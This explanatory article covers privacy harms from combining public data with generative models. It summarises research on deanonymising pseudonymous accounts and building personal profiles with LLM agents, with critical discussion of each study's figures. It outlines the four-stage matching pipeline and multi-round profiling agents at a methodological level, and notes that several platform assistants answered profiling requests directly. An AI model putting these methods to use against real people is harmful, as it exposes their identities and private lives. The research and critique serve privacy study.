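# Harms from combining harmless public data with generative models

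## How harmless pieces of public data add up to harm

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video. They include language models, which answer questions and can use tools such as web search. A generative model can combine several pieces of public information about a person, each harmless by itself, into something that hurts that person. Lawyers and computer scientists studied part of this problem long before such models existed, mostly by asking how much it takes to re-identify people in records with the names removed.

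A hypothetical nurse in a mid-sized town has three things online: a holiday photo on an open social media page, a forty-second video in which she thanks the donors at a school fundraiser, and eleven years of pseudonymous comments on a gardening forum. In the comments she has mentioned night shifts, clay soil, a flood at the end of her road and a daughter starting school. She chose to publish all of it, and a stranger would learn nothing important from any one item. But a language model that reads all eleven years of comments may work out her job, her town and her road, and connect them to a name on a hospital's staff page. An image model can turn the holiday photo into a sexual picture of her. A fraudster can use a voice model and the fundraiser video to call her father in her voice and ask for money.

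*Recombination* means putting separate, individually harmless items through a generative model so that the result harms the person they concern. The harm can be of two kinds. *Inference harm* occurs when the model works out a true fact that the person had not disclosed, such as the nurse's name and road. *Fabrication harm* occurs when the model produces a convincing fake of the person's image, voice or writing, such as the phone call. The nurse can deny the phone call and may be believed, but denying her address would not help because it is true.

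Finding the name behind a pseudonym, building a profile from scattered traces and working out where an ordinary photo was taken all lead to inference harm. Sexual images made from clothed photos, and imitations of a voice or writing style, lead to fabrication harm. Mistakes fall between the two. If the model attributes the gardening comments to the wrong nurse, the harm comes from an unintended false statement.

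### Aggregation, obscurity and context

Privacy law has a standard name, *aggregation*, for the idea that small facts add up. Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) lists it among sixteen kinds of activity that damage privacy. Solove made the list because the word "privacy" alone is too vague to help a judge, and argued that courts with a single picture of privacy either confuse different problems or miss one entirely. Aggregation is defined as the gathering together of information about a person (reproduced on the Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* page). The claim behind it is that "the whole becomes greater than the parts", because combined facts reveal new ones that the person did not expect anyone to know when she gave out the originals.

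Solove distinguished aggregation from *identification*, which links data to a living person. A company can hold a detailed file on a woman without anyone ever connecting it to her, and a checkpoint guard can identify her every morning while knowing almost nothing else about her. Recombination often requires both aggregation and identification.

The legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo challenged the list approach. Solove (2026) replied in the *North Carolina Law Review* that a taxonomy is more inclusive and better able to evolve than a search for the essence of privacy.

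For a long time, *practical obscurity* protected most people from the harm of aggregation, because finding and joining public facts about them took too much effort. The phrase came from the government in the U.S. Supreme Court case *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press organisation had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet", or criminal history summary, of Charles Medico, whose family's company the Pennsylvania Crime Commission had described as dominated by organised crime figures. They wanted only matters of public record, and argued that Medico's privacy interest in events already disclosed to the public was close to zero. The Court of Appeals had called that interest minimal at best. The justices disagreed, citing a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and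 "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information".

The ruling is narrower than the phrase "practical obscurity" suggests. It interprets one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and the Court noted that constitutional privacy and lawsuits for invasion of privacy were separate questions. The ruling let the FBI withhold a file, but a reporter with enough time could still visit the courthouses one by one. No agency controls access to the nurse's forum comments, so she was protected only by the effort it took to piece them together.

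The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave an account of privacy that does not rest on effort. Her theory, *contextual integrity*, holds that people keep their privacy when information flows by the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper on privacy in language models, list the five parameters that specify such a norm:

- the sender of the information
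- its recipient
- its subject, the person whom it concerns
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes from one to the other

On the gardening forum, the nurse is both the sender and the subject of the information. The recipients are other gardeners, the type of information is small talk about soil and shifts, and members trade advice on the understanding that nobody asks for real names. When a stranger with a grievance runs her comments through a model, the stranger becomes the recipient, the information becomes her name and road, and the understanding no longer holds. The fact that her comments were public does not settle the matter, because it establishes only who could have read them.

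The framework's main weakness is that the norms are hard to determine. Anyone can read an open forum, its members may disagree about what they owe each other, and no rules cover uses that nobody foresaw. Mireshghallah and Li call the framework valuable but hard to put into practice.

None of the three ideas fits fabrication well. The nurse never said the words in the phone call, so there was no fact to gather and no obscure record to find. The only true information that was misdirected was the fundraiser video, which reached the fraudster. Other entries in Solove's list fit better, including *appropriation*, the use of someone's identity for another's purposes, and *distortion*, which misleads other people about her.

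### How few facts it takes

Singling out one person takes less information than most people would guess. One *bit* of information cuts a group of candidates in half. Because 2²⁸ is about 268 million, 28 bits were enough to single out one of the roughly 250 million people in the United States in 1990. A fact with two equally common values supplies one bit, a fact with four supplies two, and a fact with N supplies log₂ N. The counts below come from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), a study of the 1990 census by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney.

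| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1 |
| Date of birth | 365 days × 76 years = 27,740 | 14.8 |
| Five-digit ZIP code (US postcode) | 29,343 | up to 14.8 |
| All three | about 1.63 billion | up to 30.6 |
| Needed to single out one of 248 million | | 27.9 |

Three dull facts supply almost three bits more than the task requires. There are six or seven possible combinations for every resident.

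The table says "up to" because people are not spread evenly over the combinations. One Massachusetts ZIP code had 65,001 residents, more than the 55,480 combinations of sex and birth date, so some residents had to share one. Sweeney therefore compared the number of people in each age group in each ZIP code with the number of combinations possible for that group. If there were no more people than combinations, she counted the whole group as "likely" unique. By this rule, 87% of Americans, 216 million of 248 million, were likely to be the only person with their combination.

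The famous 87% figure is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the estimate and got 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for 1990. Golle had too little detail about the earlier method to explain the gap, but suspected the data caused it, because the full 1990 count could not be queried by ZIP code.

Sweeney's counting rule would produce a gap in the same direction. Suppose a ZIP code has 7,300 residents aged 25 to 34. That equals the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex (365 days × 10 years × 2 sexes), so the rule counts all 7,300 as likely unique. But birthdays fall more or less at random, so some dates get three people and others get none. In a group of n people with the same sex, birth year and ZIP code, Golle's formula gives the share who have a birthday no one else in the group has as (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹.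 Here n is 365, so the share is about 37%.

Hayes (2014), in *American Scientist*, reached 87% by a different method. If 5,000 people draw birth dates at random from 36,500 possibilities, about 4,360 will have a date that no one else drew. Hayes called this a crude approximation, because people in large age cohorts and crowded areas are harder to single out, and cited Golle's figure of a little over 60% for the real population. It is therefore still right to say "most Americans", but not safe to say "nearly nine in ten".

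Coarser facts single out far fewer people. Golle found only 0.2% of people unique by year of birth, sex and ZIP code, because leaving out the day and month of birth removes about 8.5 bits of information. But being one of several matches gives little protection. Even with county in place of ZIP code, full date of birth and sex left 43.6% of the population in a group of five or fewer people who shared those details.

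To put a name to a unique combination of facts, someone has to find a second list that has both the facts and the name. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Many states collected hospital data that had no names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex beside the diagnosis. Anyone with both datasets could use those three fields to link them.

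Most later work on *deanonymisation*, finding the real person behind a pseudonymous account or an anonymised record, follows the method of an attack on a list of film ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find that subscriber's record. Their program scored every record by how well it matched what the outsider knew, giving more weight to rare films because fewer people had watched them. It then picked the record with the best score, unless the second best was too close, in which case it declared no match. Eight ratings were enough to pick out 99% of records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates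 were up to fourteen days out. Two ratings with dates up to three days out were enough for 68%. The attack works because the data are sparse: for the vast majority of subscribers, no other record is even roughly similar. Using reviews from the Internet Movie Database as the outside knowledge, Narayanan and Shmatikov found the Netflix records of known users, which revealed those users' apparent political preferences.

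### What generative models change

The Netflix attack was easier in one respect because its input was already a table of films, ratings and dates, whereas forum comments are unstructured text. For years, most pseudonymous accounts were out of reach because an attacker needed either structured data or a skilled investigator with many hours to spend. A language model can turn the nurse's comments into a row of such a table, listing her job, her town, the flood and her daughter's age. Models that take images can do something similar with a photo.

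Identifying people from public data has also become cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) paid $1 to $4 per profile for an AI agent that tried to name the people behind online accounts, though they acknowledge that their test profiles were easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They also say that the model uses the same signals a good human investigator would notice, and that it mainly reduces the cost. The lower cost still matters because practical obscurity has always depended on cost. It protected people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to spend a week identifying.

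The Netflix attack could expose only what the record already held, whereas a generative model can fabricate a likeness of a person doing or saying something that never happened. Zeide (2025), in *Expanding the paradigm*, a law article on generative AI and US privacy norms, notes that some models can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, compared 321 documented incidents with Solove's list and judged whether AI had created the risk in each, made an existing risk worse or changed nothing. The incidents come from a database that journalists curate, so they show what reporters noticed, up to 2023. The paper classes deepfake pornography as a risk that AI created because it considers the technology a fundamental enabler. That is arguable, since a patient retoucher could fake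 a photo long before. But a schoolchild could not, and Zeide cites reports of middle school pupils making such images of classmates.

None of this depends on *memorisation*, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data. Mireshghallah and Li describe the model as a data store in memorisation, an inference engine in inference, and a search engine over public pages in aggregation. Developers can reduce memorisation by adding noise during training, so that no single record leaves a recognisable trace. This does not protect the nurse, who might never have appeared in the training data, because the model gets her comments when someone asks the question, either from that person or from the web.

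Research on AI and privacy has studied training-data leakage far more than the aggregation of public facts. Mireshghallah and Li used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Training-data leakage accounted for 48.4% of them, the inference of personal attributes for 5.8%, and the aggregation of public facts for 0.2%. Their scheme has no category for fabricated images or voices, which Zeide treats as a separate harm alongside leakage and profiling. Leakage and aggregation are harder to tell apart for well-known people, because a model may reveal a good deal about them from its training data without looking anything up.

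Three responses to recombination are common in law and model design. *Data minimisation* means collecting, keeping and publishing no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. In the nurse's case, a forum might delete old comments. *Consent* means asking the person first. For the nurse, this raises the question of whether agreeing to publish three separate items covers what someone makes by combining them. *Refusal* means that a model declines a request, as its developer trained or instructed it to do, for instance when a stranger pastes in her comments and asks who wrote them.

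## Matching pseudonymous posts to a named person

The agent that tried to name people for $1 to $4 each was part of a larger set of experiments that Lermen and colleagues, based mainly at ETH Zurich, published in February 2026. They concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under a pseudonym. Their evidence is strong for people who have written a lot but much weaker for people who have written little. Some of their largest figures are projections.

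All the results use two measures. *Precision* is the share of a system's guesses that are right, and *recall* is the share of findable people it correctly identifies. If 1,000 people are findable and an attack makes ten guesses, nine of them right, its precision is 90% and its recall is 0.9%. An attacker can usually raise precision by accepting only the most confident guesses, but this lowers recall. Low recall leaves most of the people under attack unidentified, and low precision means that many of the names belong to the wrong people.

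### Testing an attack without unmasking anyone

Researchers can score an attack only if they know who owns each account, and usually only the owner of an anonymous account knows that. Unmasking real people for an experiment would also do them the harm the researchers were worried about. Lermen and colleagues therefore worked mostly with people who were not hiding their identities.

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, some users link to their LinkedIn page in their public biography. The team collected these accounts and used a language model to remove details that would lead a web search straight to the owner, such as their name, personal website, usernames on other sites and the names of projects they had founded. The model left in details that fit many people or point to someone else, such as a university, a city, a hobby or a colleague's name. The attack then had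 to match each account to its owner's LinkedIn page.

Too few people link their accounts for a very large test, so the team also split individual Reddit histories in two and treated the halves as separate accounts. One version separated a user's posts in the largest general film forum from their posts in five smaller film forums. Another split the history by date and discarded a year of comments in the middle, so that the two halves would not discuss the same news.

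Both methods probably overstate how well the attack would work against people who are hiding their identity. Someone who links to LinkedIn may never have cared about anonymity, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles their secret one. The team acknowledges both biases.

### An agent on the open web

In the simplest experiment, the team gave an agent a summary of each user's posts, with the identifiers removed, and let it search the web for the author. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 Hacker News users (67%), wrongly named 25, and gave no name for the rest, which means 90% of the names it gave were correct.

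Two small Reddit tests gave lower figures. Among 25 users of academic forums whose usernames revealed their real names, the agent correctly identified 13 and misidentified 5. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address to get comments on their CVs, it correctly identified 9 and misidentified 1. Lermen and colleagues think recall was low in the CV group because many of these people had written only about general software engineering, without mentioning a distinctive employer or project.

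The agent also targeted people whose identities a publisher had tried to hide. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released transcripts of 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted about AI at work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) pointed out that the interviewer's script for the general workforce included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Li tried to identify the interviewees in 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists and succeeded with 6 by matching descriptions of research projects to published papers.

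From a set of 125 interviewed scientists, Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 who had talked about their past research. It offered 11 names, and the team judged 9 to be right. The other two people's careers contradicted the transcripts in some respects. No answer key exists for these interviews, and the team says nobody can fully verify the result. The 9 matches are 27% of the scientists they tried and 7% of all 125. The 7% is a minimum, since they did not try the other 92.

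This test was smaller than the Hacker News one but more realistic, as a reader commented on Lermen and colleagues' post announcing the work. Anthropic had redacted the transcripts, and the scientists had not put their names to them. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, later ran a similar attack on all 1,250 interviews and found verifiable evidence of identity in 53, about 4%. Some of those cases led to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors, rather than to one person. Most of the 1,250 interviewees came from the general workforce, and people outside research are less likely to have a published paper that matches what they said.

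### The four stages

The agent relied on a commercial search engine, so its results do not show how much the language model contributed. They also include only one pair of precision and recall values, although an attacker could choose from a range. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack, which compares each target with a fixed pool of candidate accounts. It follows the outline of the Netflix attack and has four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate.

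In the extract stage, a language model reads a person's posts, leaves out the chatter and summarizes the rest in a short profile that can be compared with others. The profile covers details such as work, places, interests and beliefs.

At the search stage, software converts each profile into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks the candidates closest to the target. This takes little enough computation to run across tens of thousands of accounts, but the right account often ranks near the top without being first. In the date-split test, the right account was the closest candidate for about 60% of users and among the closest fifteen for about 80%.

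A language model then reasons over that shortlist and picks one candidate or none. An invented example in the paper shows the advantage over a similarity score. The target gave a film 7 out of 10 and loved one actor in a rooftop fight. One candidate gave it 8 and praised the visuals. Another gave it 6 but praised the same actor in the same scene. Both ratings are one point from the target's, but the model picks the second candidate because of the shared actor and scene.

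The last stage, calibrate, assigns a confidence to each proposed match and discards the weak ones. Similarity scores from the search stage were hardly better than a random order at separating targets who had a true match from those who had none. In the date-split test, the team got better results from a tournament, in which a model ranked the proposed matches by comparing two at a time and judging which was more plausible. The tournament raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%. But it requires a large batch of targets, so it suits someone trying to identify users across a whole site, not someone looking for one person.

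### From a LinkedIn page to a Hacker News account

In the largest test across two sites, the attacker starts with a name and looks for the pseudonymous account, as a stalker or suspicious employer might. The team searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts. The rows below show recall at three levels of precision.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
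|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning at low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search, then reasoning at high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Reasoning roughly doubles recall when an attacker can tolerate one wrong name in ten, and multiplies it by ten when the attacker will accept only one in a hundred. Most of the practical danger is at the stricter threshold, because an attacker who can trust the matches doesn't need to check them by hand.

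The classical method's 0.1% is partly a result of crude input. The team adapted the Netflix method to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as a programming language, a city or an employer, whereas the original used exact ratings and dates. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the older attack was always ineffective.

The 45.1% figure is also less reliable than it looks. In their analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same attack at the same precision with the same 89,000 accounts, and they do not explain the difference. The measure is sensitive to individual errors. A recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision then allows only four wrong ones. After one more confident mistake, the threshold must be raised to keep that precision, which can exclude many correct matches too. The figures at 90% precision are nearly the same in the two analyses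 (54.2% and 55.2%), so they are safer to quote.

Matching gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, but slowly. At 90% precision, recall with reasoning fell from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000, while recall with search alone fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. The team fitted a line to these results, on which recall with reasoning drops about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase in the pool. Extending the line gives about 45% recall for a million accounts and 27% for a hundred million, though the larger pool is more than a thousand times the size of any the team tested. For the date-split Reddit accounts, a similar projection from at most 10,000 candidates gives about 35% recall for a million, and the team warns that this estimate has large margins of error.

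### How much a person has written

The team represented each of 9,781 users only by their film reviews, with one set from the general forum and one from the smaller forums. To measure how much each user had revealed, they counted the films that appeared in both sets, then sorted the users by that count.

| Films in both sets | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
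| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Someone with ten shared films was about fifteen times as likely to be found as someone with one. But only 241 of the 9,781 users reached ten, and almost half had only one. The test also leaves out users with no shared films, because no method that uses only films could match them.

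Eight ratings were enough to pick out almost everyone in the Netflix data. Part of the difference is that Reddit users seldom state a score or the date they saw a film, so the model had to estimate both from the tone and timing of their comments. That noise also affected the older method, which used the same reviews and found essentially nobody at 99% precision.

In the date-split test, the attack could use everything a person had written, not just comments about films, and it reached 67.3% recall at 90% precision among 10,000 candidates. But Lermen and colleagues chose users with long histories. Each had at least 200 comments spread over three years or more, with at least 100 on either side of the gap. These users are like the hypothetical nurse, who had eleven years of gardening comments, and unlike someone who opened an account to ask one question.

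### When most targets have no match

In nearly all of these tests, every target really did have a match in the pool. A real attacker does not have this assurance. The author of a set of pseudonymous comments may have no LinkedIn page at all, and then every name the attack produces is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. T, the true match rate or recall, is the share of those targets whom the attack matches correctly. M, the false match rate, is the share of those targets whom it matches to the wrong person. F, the false alarm rate, is the share of targets with no match in the pool for whom it still names someone.

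Take invented rates of T = 0.30, M = 0.01 and F = 0.003, and apply the attack to 10,000 targets.

| Targets with a match | Right names | Wrong names, match existed | Wrong names, no match existed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 100 | 0 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 1 | about 30 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 | about 30 | 1% |

The attack has the same success and error rates in every row. Its precision falls sharply because a small error rate among the very many people who cannot be found produces as many wrong names as a high success rate produces correct names among the few who can.

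The team found that its attack kept a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. An attacker can reach that precision by raising the confidence threshold until false matches are very rare. The team conjectures from this that language models can find the few identifiable people even where almost nobody is identifiable.

The experiment was too small to support an estimate of 9% recall at 90% precision when only 100 in a million targets have a match. At those rates, the attack would find nine of the 100 and give just one wrong name in the whole million. But the test included only about 5,000 people without a match, and seeing no false alarms among them cannot establish a rate as low as one in a million. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the test would still have a better than one-in-three chance of producing no false alarms, but a search of a million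 people would yield nine right names and about 200 wrong ones. Lermen and colleagues do note that the measure varies a lot when matches are rare.

The formula gives higher precision when an attacker starts with a short list that probably includes the poster. Someone who knows that the gardening comments come from a nurse at a particular hospital, for example, can start with its staff page. Low precision therefore protects people less from someone with a grudge and some local knowledge than from an indiscriminate sweep.

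### Does a pseudonym still protect anyone?

Lermen and colleagues write that pseudonymity "does not provide meaningful protection online", and they doubt that safeguards in the models can do much about it. Their claim about pseudonymity is too strong as a statement about everyone, because the film attack missed 97 out of 100 people who had one film in common, even when every target could be matched.

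In response to the complaint that its subjects were easy to find, the team argues that easy subjects may inflate recall but give no reason to expect more wrong guesses about ordinary users. The team concludes that any name the attack returns is likely to be right in any setting. The premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from the team's own formula. If careful users cut T from 0.30 to 0.03 and the error rates stay the same, the attack returns fewer right names and the same number of wrong ones. Precision then drops from 97% to 75% when everyone has a match, and from 49% to 9% when one person in a hundred does.

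In their post about the paper, Lermen and colleagues give users advice that is more measured than the paper's conclusion. They suggest that people ask whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are from what they have posted. If so, an AI agent probably can too. By that test, someone who gives away very little still has some protection.

Memorisation is harder to rule out. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most language models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, so a model may have recognised some users without inferring their identities from the posts. They argue that memory alone would not explain why extra reasoning effort raised recall substantially. In the film test, for example, high effort doubled recall at 99% precision, from 1.4% to 2.8%.

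New evidence weakens that reply. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a single text. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples, so they could draw only on the text and what they had absorbed in training. The researchers also asked each model how familiar it was with the writers' names. For Reddit accounts that Claude Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. Only 19 accounts were in that group, but the result shows that more reasoning can also bring up faint memories, so a gain from reasoning does not prove that memory played a small part.

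The team's better reply is that when a model names a person correctly, the loss of privacy is the same whether it remembered or deduced the answer. The tests by Desai and colleagues suggest that memory may be the larger danger for prolific writers. Their main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, and the 3,342 people who wrote them had good reason to expect anonymity. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews from the text alone. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it a public list of the conference's reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%, which fits the point about an attacker who starts with a good list.

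Unlike the subjects of the Hacker News test, none of these reviewers had linked the text to a name. They were still easy subjects because many had published papers under their own names, and a review naturally brings out its author's technical opinions. The same study had more mixed results for ordinary accounts. Claude Fable 5.2 supplied the correct username for 31% of Reddit comments posted after its training data ended. The rate was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, 13% for people with 1 to 50, and 2% for people with none. It also varied by forum, with 79% in one about the C++ programming language and only 13% in one about anthropology.

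A model can harm someone who posted a sensitive comment from a throwaway account by linking that account to their main one. Someone who signs every comment with the same pseudonym loses nothing when a model recovers it. To identify the person, an attacker would still have to link the main account to a legal name, which is the step that Lermen and colleagues tested. Nobody has yet measured how often an attacker would succeed at both steps.

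The models are also improving quickly. Fable 5.2 named the users behind 31% of the same Reddit comments, against 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier. Lermen and colleagues used models from 2025, so their recall figures probably understate what an attacker could achieve now. False alarms would remain a problem, but Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2's stated confidence was a fairly good guide to whether its guesses were right. It gave a confidence of 25% or higher for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct.

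Ordinary users already have access to such abilities. The journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of her own unpublished essay into Claude Opus 4.7, and the model listed her as the most likely author, according to the blog post *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*. Piper has published a great deal, so the other evidence would lead one to expect success in her case. Antipov (2026) reported on the Russian security site SecurityLab, in *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником*, that an agent from Meta links accounts, old usernames and open data faster than a manual search. In the newsletter post *Warning*, wjamesau quotes a co-author of the February paper as saying that current models already have the basic capabilities, and that raising awareness of this was a major reason to publish.

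Publishers of other people's words can reduce the risk of identification, but removing names is not enough. Li and colleagues took the 53 interviews in which their attack had found evidence of identity, cleaned them in several ways, and attacked them again with three different models. After a standard tool had removed names and similar identifiers, the models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the 53 people, depending on the model. Li and colleagues then used a language model to find the details that identified each person and rewrite only those passages. That left between 0 and 7 people identifiable, but the rewritten transcripts kept only 72% to 76% of the information that the team had counted as useful to a researcher.

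## Building a profile of a person from scattered public traces

An attacker who has linked an account to a name, or who knew the name from the start, can collect other facts about the person, such as where she lives, what she earns and when she is away from home. Research on this began with the narrower task of *attribute inference*, working out personal details from what someone has written.

### What a language model infers from comments

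The standard example is a comment invented for *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) and modelled on real ones. In it, a commuter complains about a nasty junction: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the far left of the road. The comment named no city, but GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, inferred that the commuter was in Melbourne because the manoeuvre is typical there.

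To test how accurately GPT-4 could infer personal details from public comments, researchers spent about 112 hours labelling 520 Reddit profiles by hand, using comments from 2012 to 2016. The labels covered eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess from the same comments matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (63%). The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as a human labeller and was 240 times as fast.

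The 85.5% figure measures agreement with the research team's own labels, since nobody asked the Reddit users whether those labels were right. It also covers only the 1,066 attributes, out of a possible 4,160, for which the labellers had found a clue and felt quite certain of the answer. The study gives no figure for the other three-quarters, where a guess was most likely to be wrong.

GPT-4 still inferred people's locations with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, after the team ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanked out places, organisations, dates, ages and similar details. The tool would probably leave in a phrase such as "hook turn", which is not a place name but can hint at where someone lives. For facts people had stated openly, the tool cut accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9%. For the facts that labellers had found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%.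 Those percentages match nine and eight labels out of thirteen, though, so the difference may be a single label.

Later researchers have extended the method, and several have tested on SynthPAI, a public set of comments by invented users, because they cannot safely publish real people's labelled profiles. *SPARC* (2026) extends attribute inference from written posts to transcribed speech, so an attacker could use the nurse's fundraiser video for her words as well as her voice. *GraphProfiler* (2026) links each inferred attribute to its source, which would help an attacker check a guess before acting on it.

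### From a name and an employer to a long file

The Reddit users at least wrote the comments that gave them away. People also appear in material that others publish about them, such as staff pages, prize announcements and club newsletters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested how much an AI agent can gather from all such sources together. They sort what it finds into three tiers:

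- *Stated* facts appear outright on a page, such as an email address, and an ordinary search can find them.
- *Inferred* facts follow from one source that does not state them, as Melbourne follows from the hook turn.
- *Aggregated* facts appear in no single source, so the agent has to combine several, often from unrelated sites.

The agent starts with a person's full name and main employer or university and works in up to five rounds. In each round it searches the web, reads the pages that look useful and drops those that are probably about someone else. It keeps a file on the person, adding new facts and correcting or deleting old ones. At the end of each round it looks for gaps in the file, draws conclusions that need more than one source, and uses the gaps and conclusions to plan the next searches.

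Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 30 first authors from a computer science conference, who had agreed by email to take part. Human annotators checked every fact. For comparison, three computer science doctoral students, whom the paper calls human experts, did the same job without the agent.

| Method | Facts per person | Accuracy | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, with search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 4.6 |
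| Agent with Qwen3 | 19 | 78% | 2.0 |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5.3 |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 20.9 |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 13.5 |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18.2 |

Keeping a running file and searching repeatedly made a large difference. GPT-4o found nine facts as a chatbot and seventy inside the agent, with the same accuracy and in nearly the same time. Without web search, the models each produced a handful of claims, almost none of them right, so memorised training data explains very little of the result.

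Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that the agent reaches over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. In this test, only the GPT-4o version reached that accuracy within ten minutes, and it refused 30% of the requests. The Gemini version found the most correct facts. It took longer than the students but found about four correct facts a minute, while the students found less than one. Chen and colleagues do not report how many facts the students would have found if they had worked for an afternoon.

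The agent also makes mistakes that a stranger would struggle to notice. With Gemini, about seven of the 96 facts about each person were wrong, and with GPT-4.1, about 21 of the 101. The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of fact. GPT-4.1 was right about people's personality, values and beliefs only 21% of the time, compared with 98% for Gemini, but Gemini was right about name, ethnicity, sex and age only 59% of the time. Anyone who used such a file to judge a job applicant or a date would sometimes be relying on false information.

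A count of 96 facts is also less alarming than it sounds, because the largest groups were accomplishments, such as publications and awards, and links to the person's own pages. In a separate survey by the same team, people rated the sensitivity of accomplishments at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 6.9 for location and 7.0 for health and finances. Three of the four models found no health facts about anyone, and two found no financial facts.

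Academics leave unusually rich records because universities, journals and conferences routinely publish their names, employers and careers. Chen and colleagues therefore chose them as a near worst case. They then ran the agent, with GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts about themselves, which meets the claim in the abstract.

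With the same model, the number of facts fell from 101 to 68, but accuracy rose from 79% to 92%. Chen and colleagues call these results slightly more conservative than the first set, which is true only of the number of facts. The volunteers checked the facts about themselves this time, which is a likely reason for the higher accuracy. They could confirm details that an outside annotator could not verify, and they may also have let near misses pass. People who volunteer for a privacy audit may differ from those who would refuse, so the figure of 68 is a rough guide to what the agent would find about the general public.

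In the aggregated tier, the agent worked out one volunteer's weekly journey, where their family home was, and roughly how wealthy they were. It used place tags on their posts from cafés near work in one city and, at weekends, from a second city, along with their reviews of expensive restaurants in both. No single post contained any of these inferred details, and the volunteer confirmed that they were accurate. A privacy tool looking for addresses and phone numbers would miss this kind of inference harm.

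Such a profile can also make messages more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the agent's profiles to write job suggestions, product suggestions and post titles, then asked the volunteers to choose blind between these and versions written from less information. The versions based on the agent's profiles won between 70% and 97% of the comparisons. Preferring a message is far from falling for a scam, but the same tailoring would help a fraudster. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, groups automated profiling with personalised fraud as malicious uses of language models, separate from leaks of training data.

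An attacker may not need a specialized agent. Chen and colleagues also gave only usernames to the AI assistants built into large online platforms and asked for profiles. The assistants on eight of the eleven platforms in their results answered directly.

### Is looking up public facts an invasion?

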